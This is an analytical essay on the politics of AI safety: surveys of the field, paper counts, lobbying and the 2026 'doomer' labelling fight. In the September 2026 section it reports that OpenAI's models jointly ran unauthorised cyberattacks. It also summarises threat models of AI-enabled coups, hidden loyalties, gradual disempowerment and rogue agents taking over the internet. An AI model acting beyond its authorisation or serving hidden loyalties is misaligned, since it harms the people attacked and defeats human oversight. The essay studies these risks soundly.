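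Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Their three preregistered online experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025, had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

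This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one risk reduces people's fear of another. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate every risk as serious, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose among them, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The headlines were also a brief exposure compared with years of campaigning.

*Whose Safety?*, a paper by Silva (2026) with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and remained between 5% and 7% of the total. They might have increased more if safety had not attracted so many researchers, and counts of conference papers do not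 measure changes in funding or legislators' time. The charge of distraction therefore fails for public opinion, at least in the short run, and remains unproven for institutions.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro focus mainly on anti-Black racism. They draw on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West modeled humanity on one kind of person, the prosperous white man, and defined others as lesser. They suspect that people in AI safety do the same when they class some harms as catastrophes and others as merely bias. Like Gebru and Torres, they connect this with the influence of eugenics on the field's founders.

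A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and a second model checked samples of the results. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 246 (11%) mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers named Black communities, but at that rate about 40 safety papers would have done so.

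Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro counted a paper about social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced AI. This excluded many papers about race from the safety category before the counting began. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer other evidence. Across all categories, 254 papers focused on race, and only three of them described racial harm in the language of safety. Over half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers.

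Their most telling examples are studies of safety measures that cause harm. Several found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make a model behave well, disadvantaged people who speak African American English. The researchers published these results as ethics research, so a safety engineer who reads only safety papers could easily miss these faults in safety tools.

These figures do not establish Wynter's explanation, because they would look much the same if researchers had divided the work, with one group studying discrimination and the other studying attacks on models. Most of the safety research is also not about extinction. Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training account for 72% of it. Only 28 papers dealt with controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

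A division of labour is harmless only if both halves influence what companies do, but company rules do not treat them equally. The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes capable of certain kinds of harm. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold at which racial discrimination would trigger action. The two exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which requires an ethics committee review for "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

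A company could reply that it deals with discrimination under other policies and the law, which would be reasonable if those policies could also delay a release. Nvidia's framework shows that a framework can include discrimination and still serve its other purposes. A reader can therefore reject the theory behind this charge and still accept it as a criticism of what safety researchers study and what companies promise.

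Amodei's 2023 remarks were about a framework of this kind. Pérez-Urbina scored them as strongly opposed to techno-supremacy because they express little trust in technology, which is what the score measured. Silva and Oduro ask who wrote the rules, and object that companies design such frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Two critics of power can therefore reach opposite judgments of an author from the same document.

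### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Warnings about extinction may help an AI company in several ways. They advertise the power of its products, invite regulations that only large companies can afford to follow, and draw legislators' attention away from present liability and towards future disasters. Events in 2023 give some support to the suspicion that these warnings are self-interested. In March, 18 of the 19 people on Pérez-Urbina's list did not sign the letter asking for a pause. In May, Altman told the United States Senate that he favoured licensing powerful models. Later that month he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it cost their companies nothing, unlike a pause, which would have been expensive.

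But the companies have been less keen on warnings that might lead to binding rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Executives who simply wanted people to fear extinction would have had little reason to object. The executives' published texts were also becoming less alarming. After the launch of ChatGPT, most of the writers Pérez-Urbina studied praised technology more, and several began to minimise or dismiss people's concerns.

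The charge is fair against an executive who warns of catastrophe but resists every limit the warning would justify, but it makes no sense against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposal would shut down AI companies' main business.

### Who would control the machines?

Safety researchers' most direct answers to the charge that they ignore power are two papers from 2025. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to rely less on people. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies can ignore its citizens, as some oil states do. The companies can then use their wealth to influence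 the state, and this can happen even if neither wants it.

Barbrook and Cameron's essay contains an early version of the premise. They argued that Silicon Valley's skilled workers were privileged because managers could not replace them with machines. They also thought that technology could never remove the need for people to invent, build and maintain it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens if technology does remove that need.

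Jefferson's example is a reason not to rely too much on this argument. His estate could not run without its slaves, yet they had no political power. Being needed gives people influence only if they can organise, vote or refuse to work. Automation may take away one source of people's power, but some people never had the other sources, and a theory that starts from what citizens stand to lose will tend to leave them out.

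*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could help someone seize a country. It treats the chief executive of an AI company as a potential coup leader, as much as a general or a president. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse, but AI systems could replace them. The report identifies three dangers: leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into systems that others will use, and a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive access to the best models.

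These papers show that some AI safety research does consider who will own and control AI. They do not assume that alignment would solve the problem, and the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on AI that obeys its master perfectly. Their concerns are also close to Becker's fear of oligarchy. But they focus on nearly everyone losing power, and say little about harms such as an unfair hiring program or about who should pay for the damage. Most safety research addresses neither that loss of power nor these harms.

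Lazar and Nelson's complaint about who decides still applies. Companies still write their own safety frameworks, and Amodei would also leave the pace of a slowdown mainly to the leading laboratories. Governments at least answer to people other than shareholders. But if America and China decided together, as Lifland proposes, most of the world's people would have no vote in either country.

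## What studies of AI safety's members show

Most critics have classified AI safety by what its best-known people wrote or funded. Other researchers have studied its members by examining how they recruit newcomers, surveying them, and mapping who co-writes papers. None of these researchers had a random sample of the field, but they can still test some of what critics infer from texts, including the TESCREAL thesis that AI safety belongs to one ideological family.

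### How people join

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that the field is a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, it formed when overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged. They examined four kinds of activity that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

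They illustrate the result with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The same community has supplied the student's moral ideas, forecasts, career advice and technical reading.

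Ahmed and colleagues give a convincing account of how ideas spread, but they don't show how many people came to AI safety that way. They studied forums where effective altruism and longtermism were already strong. A computer security specialist who moved into AI, or a civil servant whose ministry assigned her to the subject, would leave little trace there. They also define the community partly by its interest in these ideas, so its members can be expected to share them.

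In the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed recalls meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Her encounters suggest that membership can be quite loose, with some people belonging through association rather than belief.

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) also concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI might arrive, how it might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed standard views than McLean had expected. Participants were told to give their own views and avoid deferring to other people's,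 which probably brought out more dissent than they would show in public. The sample is also too small to estimate what proportion of the field holds each view.

McLean's finding is compatible with Ahmed's. AI safety's members may talk and recruit as one community but split into several camps over their conclusions, much as economists read the same journals and use the same methods but disagree about the minimum wage.

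### Effective altruists and alignment researchers compared

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the largest source of figures on effective altruists. Its latest published wave, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. A reader commenting on Ballan's summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

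Also in 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and, with a separate questionnaire, about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the results.

| | EA Survey | AE Studio: effective altruists | AE Studio: alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | About 250 | About 125 |
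| Men | 69% | 60% | 84% |
| Age | Median 31 | Mostly over 30 | Mostly under 30 |
| Politics | 70% left-leaning | About 80% progressive | About 55% progressive |
| Right-leaning or conservative | 4.5% | 2 people | 4 people |

O'Neil was right that effective altruists are mostly men, and 75% of respondents to the EA Survey described themselves as white, so Silva and Oduro have some reason to ask whose experience the movement leaves out. The survey's political results are harder to reconcile with Torres's description of longtermism as libertarian transhumanism plus space travel. Only 7% of respondents called themselves libertarian, though a left-wing voter can hold a view that began among libertarians.

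The two AE Studio groups differed in their values as well as their politics. Effective altruists put more weight on compassion and leaned away from liberty, while alignment researchers leaned towards it. Both groups cared little for tradition. Critics therefore cannot describe the technical researchers by quoting figures for effective altruism as a whole. The differences do not show that few alignment researchers are effective altruists, however, because AE Studio deliberately kept alignment researchers out of its second sample.

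Both surveys relied on volunteers. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so its alignment sample must over-represent people who read those sites. Any estimate from it of how many safety researchers are effective altruists would probably be too high. Nobody can check how representative Rethink Priorities' respondents are, because the true makeup of the effective altruism movement is unknown. Roughly 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, and those who had drifted away from effective altruism were presumably the least likely to reply.

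The organisations that run these surveys also choose questions that suit their own interests. AE Studio wants researchers to explore neglected approaches to alignment, and reads the results as support for this. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* asked researchers and other community members about subjects including AGI's effects on animals. CaML describes it as an initial probe, meant mainly to start a discussion.

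### Do they believe in longtermism?

Pedersen and Moss (2025) analyzed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Respondents said how far they agreed with a strong version of longtermism, which says that effects on the very long-term future matter most in deciding how to do good. The average answer was neutral, but the answers formed two clusters, people who agreed and people who did not. When asked to divide the effective altruism movement's resources, respondents gave about 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to helping animals in the near term.

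Effective altruists were more united about AI. Around 70% called its risks a top or near-top priority, about as many as said the same of global health and poverty. So many of them want much more work on AI without accepting that the distant future matters most.

A reader raised Brennan's point, that fear of AI does not require longtermism, with Pedersen and Moss. They answered that people in their survey who gave AI safety a high rating allocated almost twice as much to the longtermist category. The category's label weakens this evidence because it included "global catastrophic risks", so someone who feared a disaster in 2030 would naturally put money there. But people who rated AI risk highly were also more likely to agree with an explicit statement of longtermism, which did not have this ambiguity. Brennan is right about the logic, but the survey shows that the two views still tend to go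 together among effective altruists. It can't show whether the same is true of safety researchers who have never joined the movement.

Longtermist causes had less support among AE Studio's respondents. Only about 25% of the effective altruists surveyed thought these causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk. A member of the EA Survey's team disputed this result in the comments under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, pointing out that the EA Survey had a much larger sample and that its most committed respondents gave AI the highest priority. The commenter added that "promising" may suggest a cause at an early stage, so a person could call a small cause promising and still want more money to go to a big one.

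The EA Survey is the better guide to priorities, because it had more respondents and its question was about resources. Even its highly engaged respondents allocated only 39% of resources to longtermist causes, and the less engaged allocated 30%. By either survey, a critic who assumes that an effective altruist is a longtermist will often be wrong.

### Do they hold transhumanist views?

The EA Survey asked respondents how far they agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. This was its closest question to the expectation that humanity's successors will fill the universe as software, and people who hold that expectation would presumably agree with the statement. Respondents were mildly sceptical on average, and the most common answers were "strongly disagree" and "neither agree or disagree".

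Those who did agree tended to give AI risk a higher priority. This gives Gebru and Torres some support, because it suggests that interest in a post-biological future is more common among the effective altruists who worry most about AI. It is still a minority view in the movement. None of the survey's eight statements was about longer lives, genetic enhancement or uploading, so a respondent could want all three without the survey recording it. Someone might also value digital minds because they could suffer, without wanting anyone to build them.

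Gebru and Torres also accuse the movements of a preoccupation with IQ. The evidence is mixed. *From paperclips to bombs*, an essay on how people discuss AI risk, cites a survey of LessWrong users in which the average reported IQ was 134. Only a quarter of respondents gave a figure, and people with high scores are surely more likely to report them. The average is therefore nearly worthless, but including the question does suggest an interest in IQ. Among the same users, 67% were atheists and 64% held consequentialist ethics, which judge an act by its results.

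AE Studio asked respondents to pick the one quality that does most to make a person effective, and then to predict what others would pick. They overestimated the number who would choose high intelligence by a factor of about two and a half, and underestimated how many would choose work ethic, collaboration and people skills. So the members themselves see their community as more preoccupied with intelligence than it is.

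Members made similar mistakes about each other's views on other subjects. Effective altruists overestimated their fellow members' support for longtermism. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did, and they also overestimated how many colleagues saw progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment. The answers about timing date from 2024, and later progress may well have changed them. In each case, members thought their colleagues were closer to the critics' picture of the field than they were. This is probably because members and critics both learn about the community from its most prolific writers, who hold stronger views than the average reader. If so, a classification based on famous texts will describe those writers accurately but exaggerate how much everyone else agrees with them.

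### How separate are safety and ethics?

The conceptual essay *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024; first published in 2023) argues against sorting critics of AI into two camps. In the stereotype, ethics researchers care about present injustice, see its causes as social and think AI is overhyped, while alignment researchers care about extinction, see it as a technical problem and believe the hype. Bristow and colleagues argue that both groups distrust technology companies, want regulation and support many of the same policies. Other disagreements cut across the two groups, such as whether open models are dangerous and whether intelligence is measurable.

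They accept that alignment researchers and ethics researchers really do differ. Perhaps the most basic difference is that alignment researchers think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible or zero in the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including how urgent the problem is and whether a person who talks about extinction seems sincere. The two groups also tend to hold different values. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect as many people as possible, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off.

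Bristow and colleagues warn against letting these differences become fixed, because people whose opinions on many issues line up with one group find it easier to stereotype their opponents and harder to find anyone on the other side they trust. The worry is sensible, but the essay has no sample, so it cannot show how closely people's opinions already follow their group.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller measured whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if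 they all came from the ethics list. Each group made up about 45% of the remaining papers, and under 10% used keywords from both lists.

Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The figures for the separate fields were lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a collaboration between fields counts against both of them but only once in the total. All three percentages fit a network with 277 collaborations within safety and 215 within ethics for every 100 between them:

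(277 + 215) / (277 + 215 + 100) = 83.1%

If the same people had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have been within their own field, so the separation is real and large.

But this calculation allows for only two groups, and 51% of the people in the network had used keywords from both lists. The headline figure must either exclude this majority or assign each of them to one group. It describes the distance between the specialists, and is less informative about the many people who work partly in both fields.

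Roytburg and Miller also examine who connects the two fields. They trace the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and find that the best-connected 1% of people lie on 58.0% of these chains. They conclude that contact depends on a handful of brokers. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random and left the collaborations alone, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, which is common in research. Removing the 100 best-connected people cut the top group's share to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks.

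The share of researcher pairs that a short chain can link is a better sign of distance. Chains of up to five steps linked 16.9% of the pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks, a drop of about a fifth. This suggests that the two fields are neighbouring and poorly connected, but not isolated from each other.

Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact, since an ethics researcher may read and use safety papers for years without writing one with a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields share subjects such as how to see inside an opaque model. They may be right, but a map of collaborations does not show which kind of barrier is responsible, because people who disagree about whether AI could escape control also have less reason to write a paper together.

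The choice of keywords also affects the result. Silva and Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's and found that the two agreed closely on ethics. Silva and Oduro's safety category was narrower, because Roytburg and Miller had included work on robustness and explanation. Under the broader definition, an engineer who makes an image classifier more reliable in fog may count as a safety researcher without having any view on superintelligence. In their narrower data, Silva and Oduro found 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers at the general conferences on machine learning and language, so researchers in the two fields mostly attend the same conferences, even if they seldom collaborate there.

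### What other AI experts think

Worry about extinction is also common among AI researchers who were not recruited through a forum. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Researchers who were already worried may have been more likely to reply. Still, if worry about extinction were enough to make someone a TESCREAList, the label would apply to a large share of mainstream AI researchers.

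Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that their answers fell into two broad groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Bristow and colleagues had placed this same difference in forecast near the root of the dispute.

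Of all the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the groups were not simply for and against AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. That idea is central to the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so many of these experts must have become concerned without reading them closely. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety's ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain those ideas better, but the lack of concern could instead be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject. A sample of 111 people is enough to show a broad pattern but too small to measure the size of each group.

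### How much of the money is effective altruist?

Effective altruist money was very important to the field's early organisations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a major supporter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and, in 2019, gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund added much more before his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed, who began her study that year, asked her colleagues what the study would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023. By 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever.

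These funders' priorities differed from those of ordinary members. AE Studio noticed that spending in effective altruism matched the priorities members wrongly attributed to their community, with AI and existential risk at the top. It suggested that Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than the average member did. If so, critics who classify effective altruism by its spending will make it look more worried about AI than those who classify it by its members' views.

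A grant is also poor evidence of what its recipient believes. In Hendrix's discussion, Ahmed describes computer science professors who used Future Fund money to buy themselves a term free of teaching. They regarded it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed finds this worrying because a donor can steer research without persuading anyone. That concern about influence is fair, but the example undermines any attempt to identify believers by their funding, since these professors would appear in the records as part of the movement. OpenAI, a larger example, took Open Philanthropy's money and later became one of the companies that many safety campaigners most want to slow down.

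Effective altruist donors now pay for only part of AI safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their own safety researchers, and in 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Donors can still affect who gets such jobs. In the same discussion, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the United States Congress. He asked how many other views of the future this money was crowding out. His question about access is a good one, but the advice fellows later give would be better evidence of the donors' influence than the source of their stipends.

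### The people the studies miss

These studies are least informative about the people who joined AI safety most recently. Nearly three-fifths of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted appeared in 2025, the last of their six years of data. Both surveys of members had ended by then. Someone who entered the field in 2025 or 2026, after AI had become a large industry and a subject of national politics, may have joined for quite different reasons than a student who read *Superintelligence* in 2015.

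The studies cover company staff only partly. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed named OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among their employers, but an employer made the list even if only one respondent named it. Roytburg and Miller left company reports out of their data. They also dropped authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of the total and must include many newcomers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, offers some evidence about people who move between companies and universities. It maps collaborations on AI safety and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial sides, but their credentials do not show whether they are longtermists.

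Government staff are even harder to find. AE Studio's list of employers included no state institutes, and civil servants rarely publish at conferences or post their private opinions on forums. They matter a great deal to the critics' claims because an official who tests models can influence policy more than most forum writers can. A survey of them would have to recruit through their employers instead of LessWrong. It would also have to ask separately what they expect from AI, what future they want, which policies they support and whether they call themselves effective altruists, since existing surveys show that a person's answer to one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others.

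## How "doomer" and "effective altruist" became political labels

In September 2026, members of the Trump administration used "effective altruist" and "doomer" for almost anyone who wanted AI development to slow down, including executives who had never accepted either label. Supporters of faster development had been using the words in much the same way for about three years.

### From essays to lobbying

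"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. Supporters of effective accelerationism later applied it to people worried about AI, often alongside "decel", their word for someone who wants to decelerate AI development.

Marc Andreessen offered a theory to support the insult in June 2023, four months before his manifesto. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he borrowed a story from the economist Bruce Yandle about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because legal shops had to close. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who want regulations to protect them from new competitors.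 He also said the believers had formed a cult. The theory helps explain who lobbies for a law, but it can't show whether the law is needed, because bootleggers would also profit from a ban on something truly dangerous.

Journalists then investigated the movement's funding. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December, it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Before these reports, few people outside the movement knew it had any presence in Washington.

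Two events in November 2023 made effective altruism much better known. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud; *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes him as the movement's standard-bearer until then. Two weeks later OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to the movement, fired Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days. Many people in Silicon Valley blamed the firing on the movement's fear of AI, although the board had said Altman was not consistently candid with it.

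Critics who alleged cultishness drew on stories from people who had left. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* retells several, including one from Kerry Vaughan-Rowe, who wrote in 2022 that he had watched bright, energetic members lose their spark. It contrasts these members with leaders who enjoyed special privileges, such as a castle in the Czech Republic that an effective altruist organisation had bought. Such stories are good evidence that some groups treated people badly, but poor evidence about the average group, because they leave out contented members who stayed.

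David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcaster who became Trump's AI czar and still advises him, grouped the donors, the fellows and the believers together as the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", in which the armed forces and the arms makers each had an interest in the other's growth. According to Scribner, Sacks means organisations linked to effective altruism whose push for tougher regulation could handicap America. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations written in its own favour.

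Gebru and Torres had also traced the donors' money, but they concluded that it was driving the race to build AGI, whereas Sacks concluded that it was slowing that race. Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and much of AI safety, so a list of its grants isn't enough to determine which effect was larger.

Opponents of regulation were also well funded. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, found that over 80 people with large followings on X had probably taken money to share articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a group connected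 to Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz. The publisher is a watchdog that campaigns against the industry. Its evidence for most of the payments is indirect, but it is enough to show that some of the hostility to doomers on social media was probably paid for.

### September 2026

By the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, OpenAI's models had worked together, without human help, to carry out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised. In his statement, Coxon accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives", as Murphy (2026) recalls in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

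On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Dario Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Washington time, warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk endorsed it about an hour later, Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

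Sacks replied late that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, everyone would know this was "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The midterm elections were 51 days away. Refusing the dare would not prove the companies insincere, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it may want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. Anthropic and OpenAI did commit to one part of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, which would let them watch the work without slowing it.

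On Monday 14 September, President Trump joined in with a series of posts. He called the warnings a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stirring up panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped fear of AI with the investigation of his links with Russia, climate change and his two impeachments. The same day, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during an onstage interview in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over Huang's phone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax.

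Trump also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. Sacks's answer, that regulation would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors, does not fit Trump's premise. The companies' leaders would have a selfish reason to seek regulation that protected them, but not regulation that crippled them.

Neither Trump's posts nor Sacks's challenge, as Basu and Berkowitz report them, mentioned effective altruism. The Defense Department introduced it early that week with a post on X that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. By 17 September, *Behind the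 Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a coordinated effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo naming Amodei began to circulate in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, so it is better evidence of how Trump's allies planned to argue than of government policy.

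### What the memo's author chose

The memo's central claim is that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds over Americans. It also portrays effective altruists as a cultish fringe group and mentions abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried.

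Each of the four comparisons starts from a topic that effective altruists do discuss, but the word "over" exaggerates their view. Most effective altruists hold that a stranger abroad matters as much as a fellow citizen, not more. They send money abroad because it does more good there. Peter Singer, whose argument about poverty inspired the movement, cites GiveWell's figure of $1.4 billion for charities that should save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. Few American charities could save a life for that little, because American hospitals already provide the cheapest life-saving treatments.

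The same change turns concern for shrimp into a preference for shrimp. Strong longtermism comes closer to the memo's description, but effective altruists disagree about it.

The charge of caring more about machine minds than about Americans is also hard to reconcile with the charge of doomerism, because someone with those priorities would have little reason to fear that machines might replace Americans. The founders of effective accelerationism are the futurists least worried about that prospect, and they share the administration's desire for fast AI development.

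The memo links Amodei to these views by association. It lists him and his sister Daniela among the people who "built" the effective altruist network, notes that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". The ties are real, but the memo does not directly connect Amodei with abortion, veganism or rights for digital minds. To make that connection, a reader has to assume that he shares the oddest opinions of people he knows. The memo also exaggerates his role in the network's history, since he was an early donor and not a founder.

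Curi and Caputo describe nothing in the memo about eugenics or merging with machines, the points Gebru and Torres put first. The memo's author apparently had no use for them. Criticizing the hope of merging with machines would also have meant criticizing Musk, who owns a company that makes brain implants, and Peter Thiel, and both men have supported Trump. The four comparisons also don't address whether AI is dangerous. People who care about shrimp could still be right that a colony of rogue AI agents could take over the internet.

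One of Curi and Caputo's sources explained the choice of Amodei by calling him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation". Others said Trump's allies saw him as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had asked for the same slowdown, so Amodei's proposal alone does not explain why he was chosen.

### The same label on the left

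Left-wing writers had criticised effective altruism for years, so the administration's attack put them in an awkward position. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an article in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) mocks the White House for its hostility "to both effectiveness and altruism" but does not defend the movement. Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves, whereas the memo had portrayed effective altruists as caring too much about foreigners.

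Jacob Davis made a related complaint in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He accepts the ideal of helping distant strangers but objects that more and more of the money goes to other effective altruists. One of his examples is Manifund, a fundraising body that hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried who had also been convicted of fraud. Another critic accused the movement of helping foreigners. The two may both be right about part of its spending, since buying mosquito nets helps foreigners, while funding a forecasting institute in Berkeley mostly pays people who share the donor's outlook.

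Émile Torres made the attack closest to the memo's. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) was published on 18 September, a few days before the memo began to circulate. In it, Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and effective altruism a dangerous cult, and expected the sale of Anthropic's shares to bring the movement many billions of dollars. The two attacks share a genealogy and an insult, but Torres wants AI development to stop, whereas the memo's author was defending it.

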